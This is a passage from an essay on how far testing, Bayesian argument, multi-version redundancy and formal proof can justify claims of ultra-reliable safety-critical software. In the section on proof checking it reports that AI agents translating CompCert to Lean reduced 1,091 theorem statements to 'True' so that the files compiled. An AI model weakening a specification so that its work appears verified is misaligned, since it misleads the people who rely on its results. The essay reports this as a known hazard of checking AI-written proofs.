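This happens because testing finds the faults that cause the most failures first. In the IBM data mentioned earlier, a fault of the most common kind caused a failure about every 19 months, and one of the rarest kind about every 5,000 years. In the first product listed, the most active 2 per cent of faults account for about two-thirds of all failures, and the rarest third for less than 1 per cent. Removing the first few faults therefore helps a great deal, while removing hundreds more achieves little. This is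 good news for ordinary software. But a single fault of the rarest kind would still cause a failure about every 44 million hours. If that failure were catastrophic, the rate would be more than 20 times the aircraft limit of one in a billion hours, so a flight-control program has to be free of faults that its testers would have almost no chance of seeing.

Butler and Finelli estimated how long this would take. They used a program from an earlier experiment whose chance of failing on an input had dropped from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the curve fitted to these results, each correction cut the chance of failure to about a quarter. For a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, a program that processes ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than three in a million billion inputs. The curve reaches that level once the programmers have removed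 23 bugs. Finding the 23rd would take about 10¹⁴ test inputs, or 340,000 years at a tenth of a second each, not counting the time spent on the first 22. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures are generous to the models, because they assume that a trend fitted to six points continues for another eleven orders of magnitude.

Growth models have another weakness in safety-critical work, at any level of reliability. They assume that the latest correction worked, but programmers sometimes introduce a new fault while removing an old one, and there is no limit to how much harm the new fault can do. In some large systems, corrections eventually become as likely to make matters worse as better. Littlewood's cautious remedy is to treat the corrected program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the last change,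 so the assessor has to use the first table again.

### What prior belief can add

If testing alone cannot support a claim, the rest has to come from what the assessor believed beforehand, and the question becomes what could justify so strong a belief. A manufacturer might point out that its development method has always succeeded. Suppose the method has produced *n* programs, all of which met the requirement, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it. The probability that the next program will also meet the requirement is then

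(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

After ten successes out of ten, the probability that the next project will succeed is 11/12, which leaves a doubt of about 8 per cent. Reducing the doubt to 1 per cent takes 98 successes out of 98. Each success must be a program known to be ultra-reliable, and people can know that only after many copies have been in service for years. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this calculation optimistic, because it treats the new program as the same sort of thing as the old ones.

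Assessors also find it hard to state a complete prior, because it requires a probability for every possible failure rate. With conservative Bayesian inference, a method from Bishop and colleagues, they need to state only one point of the prior. The calculation then uses the prior that is worst for the program among all those that agree with that point.

Take an expert who is 99 per cent confident that a pfd is below 0.0005. In the worst prior consistent with this, the 99 per cent sits at exactly 0.0005 and the other 1 per cent belongs to a program that fails every time. The probability that the program fails on the next demand is therefore

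0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495,

about 20 times what the expert claimed. This undermines a habit that Bishop and colleagues had seen in real safety cases, where an assessor who is fairly confident of one in 10,000 claims one in a thousand "to be on the safe side". On belief alone, that is safe only if the confidence is at least 99.91 per cent.

After 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case probability drops from 0.010495 to 0.000573, because a program that usually fails would almost certainly have failed at least once by then. The worst remaining possibility is a program that fails about one time in 50. Further testing can lower the result only slightly, and never below 0.0005, because the expert has not said how the 99 per cent is spread below that figure and the method assumes the worst.

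The expert can get past this barrier by giving some probability to the program having no relevant faults. This probability of perfection differs in kind from a claim about a very small pfd. An engineer can reasonably think that a simple, carefully checked program may be completely right. It is much harder to justify saying that a program is too complicated to be free of faults but will fail only once in ten million demands. Suppose the expert keeps the same 1 per cent of doubt and also thinks the program is 90 per cent likely to be perfect. By Bishop and colleagues' formula, 1,000 failure-free demands then reduce the worst-case probability to about 0.00003, compared with 0.0005 without the belief in perfection.

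Perfection also suits systems with long lives, because a perfect program is as safe in its thirtieth year as in its first. If a program has a 90 per cent probability of being perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 10 per cent. The one-in-a-billion limit gave about the same chance for the aircraft fleet described earlier, but the argument from perfection doesn't require a claim about the failure rate. The comparison makes perfection look somewhat better than it is, because nothing limits how often the program will fail if it has a fault.

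Littlewood saw a use for the idea in safety systems that pair a complex main channel with a simple backup. Two separately built channels tend to fail on the same demands, so an assessor can't multiply their failure probabilities. Littlewood instead multiplied the main channel's pfd by the probability that the backup is imperfect, assuming the worst case, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does. If the main channel's pfd is one in 10,000 and the backup has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the pair has a pfd of one in a million. Testing the pair directly to that level would take 4.6 million demands. The calculation still assumes that whether the backup is imperfect is independent of whether the main channel fails, but this is easier to believe than that two faulty channels fail independently. Somebody must also justify the 1 per cent figure, and testing the main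 channel doesn't help with that.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many failure-free demands an assessor needs to be 99 per cent sure that the next 46 will also succeed. If every pfd is considered equally likely beforehand, the answer is 4,602. If the assessor specifies only a few points of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, it rises to between 39,000 and 47,000. If one failure occurs along the way, the totals rise to about 9,200 and to between 52,000 and 63,000 respectively. For some partly stated priors, no number of later successes can support the claim after a single failure. Much of the apparent efficiency of ordinary Bayesian assessment therefore comes from details of the prior that the assessor may have no evidence for.

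### Slow systems and small programs

The very long testing times apply to systems that process many inputs an hour. A system that acts rarely has fewer chances to fail, and testers may be able to run its cases much faster than they arise in service. Butler and Finelli calculated how this affects testing time for the same requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second.

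| Inputs in real use | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli acknowledged this exception to the limit but doubted that it would help often. A flight-control program has to respond ten times a second or more, and slower systems usually do more work on each input, so each test takes longer, even without counting the time to check the answer. But shutdown systems and alarms act rarely, and many are simple.

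In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory described an automated set-up that tested a control algorithm already in service at 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that rate, one core takes about four hours to run the 4.6 million tests needed to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core machine could try them all within a day. Even when a monitoring program has too many possible inputs to test, only a few million may require a shutdown, and testers can try all of those.

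Ashmore also showed that without an estimate of a program's failure rate, engineers can spend money improving the wrong part of a system. Suppose a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup has a failure rate of one in 100, and C has a rate of one in 100,000. Analysts often enter an absurdly small figure for the program, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the only part worth improving. If the program's true rate is one in 100 and the two fail independently, the program and its backup fail together about once in 10,000, ten times as often as C fails. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would have been enough to direct the money to the program and its backup.

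Ashmore accepted that real-time control software is different. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million hours would take 4.6 million hours of testing, which he thought was barely plausible.

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to prove a program correct for some inputs and randomly test only the rest. Ray and Thakkar's *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a tool that does this. In their example, a monitor always returns the right answer for inputs below 50, which make up 99.4 per cent of real use, but might fail above that. Random testing would therefore spend about 99.4 per cent of its runs on inputs that cannot fail. The tool proves the monitor correct for inputs below 50 with a single query to an automatic solver and uses all its test runs on the rest. On programs whose failures were rare and concentrated in a few regions, it needed up to a hundred times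 fewer runs than random testing for the same guarantee.

That is a large saving for a claim of one in a million, but a hundredfold saving on 4.6 billion hours would still leave 46 million hours. The tool also requires an exact description of how often each input occurs, and the inputs must vary independently. A flight-control program doesn't meet this second condition, because height, speed and descent rate change together, and they matter most when they change in unusual ways.

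### Does a program have a fixed chance of failing?

Many practising engineers reject the whole calculation. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue for this view in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, mainly by attacking the assumption that *p* stays the same from one run to the next. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. It works correctly 65,535 times, then is certain to fail on run 65,536, when the counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

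These examples undermine statistical testing less than they seem to. By the zero-failure formula, 65,535 runs without a failure support a claim of fewer than about seven failures per 100,000 runs, and one failure in 65,536 is well below that rate. The claim is true as a long-run average, but a low average is little reassurance if every copy of the program fails at the same time.

Their point about the length of tests is more serious, because the formula counts a million copies running for an hour each the same as one copy running for a million hours, although a fault that builds up over time will show itself only in a long run. The Patriot battery at Dhahran missed its target because an error in its clock had been growing for 100 hours. Tests lasting an hour or two, each beginning with a restart, would not have revealed the error, however many were run. Butler and Finelli had already noted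 that if the chance of failure changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each stage, which takes more testing than their tables show. Salako and Muhammad report that even slight dependence between one demand and the next can noticeably change what an assessor may conclude.

The objection therefore makes the limit tighter. It does not support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, and Daniels and Tudor do not suggest that it does. They are mainly worried about modest claims, because manufacturers are pressing regulators to accept ready-made software based on its long service history, and assuming a constant *p* makes such histories look better than they are. They also accept that the assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between demands, the kind of system for which statistical testing is most practical.

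Some critics would go further and drop probabilities for software altogether. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short look back at their earlier paper, describe respected colleagues who think such numbers waste resources and invite self-deception, and who want better development practices instead. Others, they report, cite the impossibility of proving a failure probability of one in a billion as a reason to leave certification as it is. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two camps disagree about which practices will lead to fewer accidents, and that how often accidents will happen is a question of probability. This seems right. A regulator who approves a program without giving a number is still judging that it will fail rarely enough, and leaving out the number makes that judgment harder to check.

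### Doubts about the test itself

Other writers often credit the 1993 paper with a fixed limit, typically a pfd of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they had never set one. They had shown how much failure-free operation a given claim needs at a given level of confidence, and left readers to decide whether that was feasible. Feasibility depends on the system, since a nuclear protection program may be a few lines of code with no operating system, while air traffic control involves huge networks of interacting programs. It also changes as computers get cheaper. Requirements have changed too, and the protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a pfd of one in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B's protection system 20 years before.

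With fast computers and good emulators, the number of tests is no longer always the obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini thought doubts about the test equipment and the oracle had become more important. For example, an assessor might see a 2 per cent chance that the oracle cannot detect some dangerous kind of failure. Without other evidence about failures of that kind, the assessor's doubt about them could remain as high as 2 per cent whether the software passed a million tests or a billion. Ashmore's oracle was a formal specification that a computer could execute, so any mistake in the specification would have carried over into the marking of all 4.6 million tests.

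The operational profile raises the same difficulty. If the profile is wrong, running more tests from it makes the assessor more confident in a wrong failure rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses an explicit model of operating conditions to calculate how many random tests are needed, which at least lets other people see the assumed profile and dispute it.

Poor records can mislead even a careful assessor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The paper compares an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred with one whose log records only that something went wrong. Both start with the same beliefs and assume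 the worst that those beliefs permit. They reach the same conclusion as long as the monitor never fails. After one failure, the better-informed assessor may permanently lose all confidence in the monitor, because his beliefs allow for the possibility that an accurate monitor would never fail in that way. The assessor with the vaguer log can regain confidence after enough further successes, so having less information can leave him more optimistic.

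The permanent loss of confidence does not occur if the assessor has evidence that even a good monitor sometimes makes each kind of mistake. But the study also assumes that someone can tell when the monitor was wrong. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, and engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. Salako and Muhammad do not model the uncertainty in that reconstruction.

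## Experiments on redundancy with independently written programs

A backup computer protects against hardware failure, but if it runs the same program as the main computer, it has the same software faults. This is why NATS's backup system stopped on the same flight plan as the main system. N-version programming is meant to avoid this. Several teams write the program separately from one specification, all the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority answer. If the teams make different mistakes, the correct versions outvote the faulty one.

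Separately written programs were already in service by the 1980s. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention the Airbus A310, where two different programs control the slats and flaps and the system disconnects if their outputs disagree for too long. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Two programs are enough if the system can respond safely to a disagreement, but a system that has to keep working needs at least three, so that it can choose an answer by majority vote.

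### What independence would be worth

Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions, each of which fails once in a million runs. The vote fails when two or more versions fail on the same run. If they fail independently, any given pair fails together with probability 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹², and there are three pairs, so the vote fails with probability 3 × 10⁻¹² per run. At one run a second, the chance of failure in an hour is

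3 × 10⁻¹² × 3,600 ≈ 10⁻⁸,

or about one in a hundred million. By the zero-failure formula, supporting the one-in-a-million claim for each version takes 4.6 million runs, or 53 days. Testing the voted system directly to the same standard would take about 49,000 years. Independence would therefore remove most of the obstacle that defeats statistical testing.

Without independence, little can be inferred from the three versions' failure rates about how often the vote will fail. Butler and Finelli put the probability of failure in an hour between zero and about one in 100. Their upper figure assumes that the system fails whenever any one version does. But a vote fails only if at least two versions are wrong, so the true worst case is half that, about one in 200. This is still half a million times the probability calculated by assuming independence, and somewhat worse than using one version alone.

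### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program took up to 100 radar echoes, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

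The experimenters then ran every version on the same million random inputs and, for each input, compared its 241 outputs with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million such inputs would correspond to about 20 years of use.

The 27 programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, gives 127 as the number of inputs on which two or more versions should have failed if failures were independent, based on the individual failure rates. The actual number was 1,255. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight versions failed.

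One pair of programs shows how strong the dependence could be. A version from Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs and one from Irvine on 936. If their failures had been independent, about two inputs would have made both programs fail, but 325 did.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but sometimes give different answers at the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by examining the angle at one of them, and forgot that the angle could be either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and a second program to fail 37 times. The first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

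These shared faults also weaken a popular testing method, in which testers run two versions on the same inputs and treat matching outputs as proof that both are right. The method needs no separate oracle, but it can't detect a mistake that both versions make in the same way.

### The dispute over the result

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had proposed N-version programming with a colleague in the 1970s, and from three of his former students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson (1990) quoted their objections and answered them in turn.

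The critics said that a later UCLA experiment, with six flight-control programs in six languages, had reached a different result. It had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that independence concerns failures rather than faults, and that the UCLA team had not reported how often its programs failed together. Programs with different faults can fail on the same input, as many had in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The two also noted that testing after acceptance found five more faults in the UCLA programs, two of them identical. This is a very small sample, but it suggests that testing removes individual mistakes more readily than shared ones.

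The critics also called the programming casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had done their own testing first and that the acceptance tests served only to screen out unsuitable programs. Failure rates published from the UCLA experiments were much higher than Knight and Leveson's. The critics also complained that the six-page specification left little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA's 64-page specification left less, because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results.

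Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a vote should count as failed only if the versions agree on a wrong answer, not if they all disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that under this definition, a program that stopped on every run would count as perfectly reliable. Their objection is right for flight controls, which have to keep working, but Joseph's definition makes more sense for the Swedish railway, where the signals turn red if the programs disagree.

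The critics' best point was that the programmers were students working on a small problem, with programs averaging about 550 lines. Knight and Leveson had already said that their result might not extend to other applications. But the critics offered no measurements showing that better methods produce independent failures. NASA then ran an experiment with four universities, using methods close to UCLA's. John Kelly, another of the critics, was on the team. The results also contradicted the assumption that the programs fail independently.

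### How much voting gained

Redundancy can still be useful even if the versions do not fail independently. The experiments also measured how often a vote of three versions failed, averaged over many possible trios. The NASA figures come from the project behind *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, led by David Eckhardt. The most recent figures come from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students.

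| Experiment | Versions | Failure rate of one version | Failure rate of a vote of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | about 19-fold |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | about 30-fold |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 0.00039 | 0.00013 | about 3-fold |

A 19-fold improvement is worth having, though it may not justify paying for three programs. If Knight and Leveson's versions had failed independently at their individual rates, the average vote would have failed about once in a million inputs, an improvement of more than 600-fold. An assessor who assumed independence would have understated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

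In the 2026 experiment, the agents used models from several companies and wrote in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language or the agent did not prevent these shared failures. In 146 pairs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

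Most of these failures came from one geometrical mistake. Two of the conditions require the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle passing through all three, which is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle. If two of the three programs in a vote had this fault, the vote failed on as many as 419 inputs, about as many as one faulty program alone.

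Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with agents is useful. The results show that voting protects against an unusually bad program. One program accounted for more than half of all failures, and the others always outvoted it when it was the only one wrong. Without it, the average program would have failed on about 173 inputs, not much more than the 131 for the average vote, so voting did little about the mistake that many of the programs shared.

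### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Programmers may make the same mistakes because they read the same textbooks or misread the same sentence in the specification. In 1985, Eckhardt and L. D. Lee showed that programs can be expected to fail on the same inputs even if the teams work independently, because some inputs are harder than others.

In their model, each input has a difficulty, which is the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team will fail on it. If an input has difficulty θ, two separately written programs both fail on it with probability θ². Averaging over all the inputs that arise in use gives

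P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what the result would be if the programs failed independently. The variance makes the result worse unless every input is equally difficult, in which case the variance is zero.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each team has a one-in-ten chance of getting any given hard input wrong but never fails on the rest.

| | On a hard input | Over all inputs | If failures were independent |
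|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Two versions both fail | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| A vote of three fails | 0.028 | 0.00028 | 0.000003 |

Each program fails on one input in a thousand, so an assessor who assumed that programs written by independent teams fail independently would expect two of them to fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on one in 10,000, because the first program fails only on hard inputs, and on those the second has a 10 per cent chance of failing instead of 0.1 per cent.

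Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the same inputs are hard for both methods and can be negative. In the example, if the second method had an equally large but separate set of hard inputs, the two programs would never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. If half the hard inputs were common to both methods, the programs would fail together once in 20,000. So forcing teams to work differently is a sensible way to build a system, but an assessor needs to know how much the hard inputs overlap.

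The faults in the 1986 programs fit this explanation. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined them and offered a model of why non-identical faults cause failures on the same inputs. The faults were related through what the programs were calculating for those inputs, and often the faulty lines did not resemble each other. The AI agents 40 years later also had trouble with angles at limited precision. Ron and colleagues blame the specification because it leaves open which of two mathematically equivalent comparisons to use. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of the common faults in their experiment came from defects in the specification.

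### What a hundred years of testing can miss

An experiment can refute independence only if its programs fail together often enough to be observed. Butler and Finelli illustrate the problem with three versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail about three times in ten billion hours. If two versions actually failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years, or about 876,000 hours, would still have a 92 per cent chance of producing no coincident failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate about 300 times too low.

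Experimenters can avoid the long wait for failures by studying less reliable programs, as Knight and Leveson did. But even if such programs failed independently, applying the result to flight controls would mean extrapolating over several orders of magnitude in failure rate. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove a model of coincident failure but cannot prove it for ultra-reliable software.

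Measuring the dependence between versions, instead of assuming they are independent, does not help either. Littlewood and Strigini point out that measuring it on the system itself requires running the system for as long as measuring its failure rate directly would. Estimating it from earlier projects requires many similar systems with known dependence, and success on those would not guarantee success on the next one.

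### A complex channel with a simple backup

Littlewood's calculation avoids this difficulty for a system with a complex main channel and a simple backup that may be perfect, but it assumes that the backup's imperfection is independent of the main channel's failures. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows when that assumption holds. Sizewell B's two protection systems prompted Littlewood's idea.

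Let *p*A be the pfd of the complex channel, A, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. Either channel can shut down the plant on its own, so the system fails only if both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(system fails) = P(A fails and B fails)
≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
= *p*A × *p*B.

The second line assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The last line can multiply the two probabilities because, once *p*A and *p*B are known, A's failure gives no further information about whether B is perfect. A's failure suggests that the current demand is hard, but whether B contains a fault anywhere does not depend on which demand arrives.

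Nobody knows the two values exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the designers understood the safety requirements. If they did, *p*A is 0.001 and *p*B is 0.01. If they misunderstood them, *p*A is 0.1 and B is certainly imperfect, so *p*B is 1. The assessor's average values are about 0.002 for *p*A and 0.02 for *p*B, and multiplying them gives about 0.00004. But averaging the product over the two possibilities gives about 0.001, which is about 25 times higher.

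Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* for mistakes common to both channels and assuming that any such mistake makes the system fail. The bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*A × *P*B,

where *P*A and *P*B are the assessor's average values when there is no common mistake. With *C* at one in 100,000, *P*A at one in a thousand and *P*B at one in a hundred, the system's pfd is at most about two in 100,000. Half of that comes from *C*, and improving the channels cannot reduce it. British nuclear guidance recommends not claiming less than one in 100,000 for common causes, so on this approach even two excellent channels cannot support an ultra-high claim.

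Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, address the same problem without assuming that the assessor's beliefs are independent. One of their results, which Littlewood and Rushby describe, lets the assessor multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that *p*A is below one in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident of the same for *p*B, can be 85 per cent confident that the system's pfd is below one in a hundred million. This holds however the beliefs are related, but it does not limit the system's pfd in the other 15 per cent of cases.

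In practice, the theorem also requires that the channels share very little equipment and that B never fails in its final tests, since a single failure would disprove the claim that it is perfect. B must also be specified to respond to the right conditions. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 flown by American Airlines stalled and began rolling violently. A monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees a second as impossible and therefore as evidence of a faulty data connection, so it triggered a reset. The reset blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Because the monitor was following its specification, even a perfect program would have triggered the reset.

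The figure for *P*B is the hardest to justify. Littlewood and Rushby chose one in a hundred as a cautious value, acknowledging that assessors have no experience of estimating probabilities of imperfection. Burns and Littlewood (2010) apply the result to programs that must meet deadlines in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. They think one in a thousand, perhaps even one in 10,000, is reasonable for a simple channel with thorough analysis. They also describe how such analysis can go wrong. In 1994, researchers published a proof of a method for calculating the longest delays on the CAN bus, a network that connects computers in cars. Manufacturers used the method to verify systems in at least 20 million cars before other researchers found a flaw in it in 2007. Burns and Littlewood say the flaw would not have caused any missed deadlines.

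## Mathematical proof and the size of program it can cover

A mathematical proof is the best justification an assessor can have for calling a simple backup program "probably perfect". It can cover every input, including those testers would never reach. But it shows only that the program meets its specification, on a computer that behaves as the proof assumes.

### Proving a small program

This program divides a whole number *a* by another, *b*, by repeated subtraction:

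```
q = 0
r = a
while r >= b:
    r = r - b
    q = q + 1
```

The specification lets the program assume that *a* is not negative and that *b* is greater than zero. When the program stops, *q* must be the quotient and *r* the remainder, which means that

*a* = *q* × *b* + *r*, and 0 ≤ *r* < *b*.

To prove this for all *a* and *b*, we need an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that *a* = *q* × *b* + *r* and *r* is not negative. That leaves four statements to prove, called proof obligations:

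1. The invariant is true at the start. It is, because *q* = 0 and *r* = *a*.
2. Each pass keeps it true. The loop runs only if *r* ≥ *b*, so *r* − *b* is not negative, and (*q* + 1) × *b* + (*r* − *b*) is still equal to *a*.
3. When the loop stops, the result is right. It stops only when *r* < *b*, and the invariant supplies the rest.
4. The loop does stop, because *r* falls by at least 1 on each pass and cannot go below zero.

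Unlike exhaustive testing, this argument takes no longer for 64-bit numbers than for 27-bit ones. Its weak point is the specification. If the specification omits the requirement that *r* < *b*, there is a valid proof that a useless program, which only sets *q* to 0 and *r* to *a*, meets it.

In formal verification, people write a proof in the language of a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic.

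No tool can find proofs for all programs without human help. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A tool that could check any program against any specification could also decide this, so it can't exist. Real verifiers therefore sometimes fail to reach an answer or raise false alarms. Engineers can still prove particular programs correct, and they can rewrite a program when a proof is hard to find.

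Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer's memory is finite, so a tool could in principle visit every state a program can reach, and tools called model checkers do this for small designs. But each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, and with 300 bits there are more states than atoms in the observable universe. The proof of the division program avoids this "state explosion" by covering all the states with the same algebra, but somebody had to think of the invariant. Finding the thousands of invariants needed for a large program used to take years of expert work.

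### Parnas's objections

Parnas devoted one of his missile-defence essays to program proofs. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines that did easily defined mathematical tasks, and automatic provers were just as limited. The missile-defence software had no specification, and if somebody wrote one, it might be wrong or incomplete. He trusted proofs that were short, polished and carefully read, but expected a proof of this software to be long, complex and read only by its author. The practical proof methods applied mainly to programs that do one thing at a time. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it made extremely unrealistic assumptions.

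He found it inconceivable that anyone could convincingly prove even a small portion of the software. The field has since made a great deal of progress on most of these points.

### From 500 lines to whole kernels

The best known proof to exceed the size limit was for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system that controls what all other programs may do. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that developed it, proved 7,500 lines of the C correct. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of C verified. The whole project took about 25 person-years, which works out to about 300 lines of verified code per person per year.

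The original proof, published in 2009, assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct, and did not cover the assembly code or the code that starts the machine. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes later proofs that remove the assumption about the compiler by showing that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code.

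CompCert removes the same assumption for other programs. It is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program visibly does only what the C source allows. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version was 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years. The equivalent part of the current version has 149,038 lines.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved the correctness of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system from MIT, using AI agents to write the proofs. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, slightly less than the verified part of seL4, but its proof is 1.6 million lines long, eight times the length of seL4's. The proof covers the binary file, including the start-up code, running on eight processor cores that share memory. One of the theorems is that if a user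 types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a few listed error messages.

The largest kernels proved correct have not grown much in lines of code since 2009, though the proofs cover far more of what the machine does. A missile-defence program of 10 million lines would have been about 20,000 times as large as the largest program proved correct in 1985, and would be somewhat over 1,000 times as large today.

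A verified kernel can still make a large unverified program less dangerous. The xv6 theorem holds whatever program a user runs in a restricted mode. That program may print nonsense, but it cannot corrupt the kernel, and after a restart the system again behaves as specified. Engineers who can confine the parts that don't matter for safety may need to verify only a few thousand lines of code.

### Proofs that nobody reads

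The flawed analysis of the CAN bus, which stood for 13 years, supports Parnas's distrust of proofs that depend on human readers. Computer checking removes most of that dependence, and checked proofs can now be very long. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, has about 17.4 million lines of Lean. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The seL4 proof would make a stack half a metre high if printed. In the same format, the Riemann proof would fill some 300,000 pages and make a stack about 43 metres high.

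A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified "both the statement and the proof", as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the whole proof through two independent checkers, which took about 28 and 3 minutes, so length alone is no longer a reason to distrust a proof.

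The checkers could themselves have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that different versions are unlikely to contain the same bug, but Knight and Leveson's experiment makes this less reassuring. It is more reassuring that two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

A proof checker also cannot be used to confirm that a theorem is the one people wanted. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of tools for checking Lean proofs, warns that an AI-written file can compile without errors even though it proves a weakened version of the intended statement. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem when AI agents translated CompCert from Rocq to Lean. The files had compiled, but the first audit found 1,091 theorems whose statements the agents had reduced to "True", which is trivial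 to prove.

This danger was easy to rule out for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a definition of it. Sutherland confirmed that the proof was of that definition and assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. New software has no agreed definition in a library to check a proof against.

### Concurrency and broken hardware

The xv6 proof also answers much of what Parnas wrote about concurrent programs. The theorem holds for every order in which the cores, the disk and the interrupt hardware might act between any two steps of a program. It also holds if the power fails at any moment and the machine restarts with its memory wiped.

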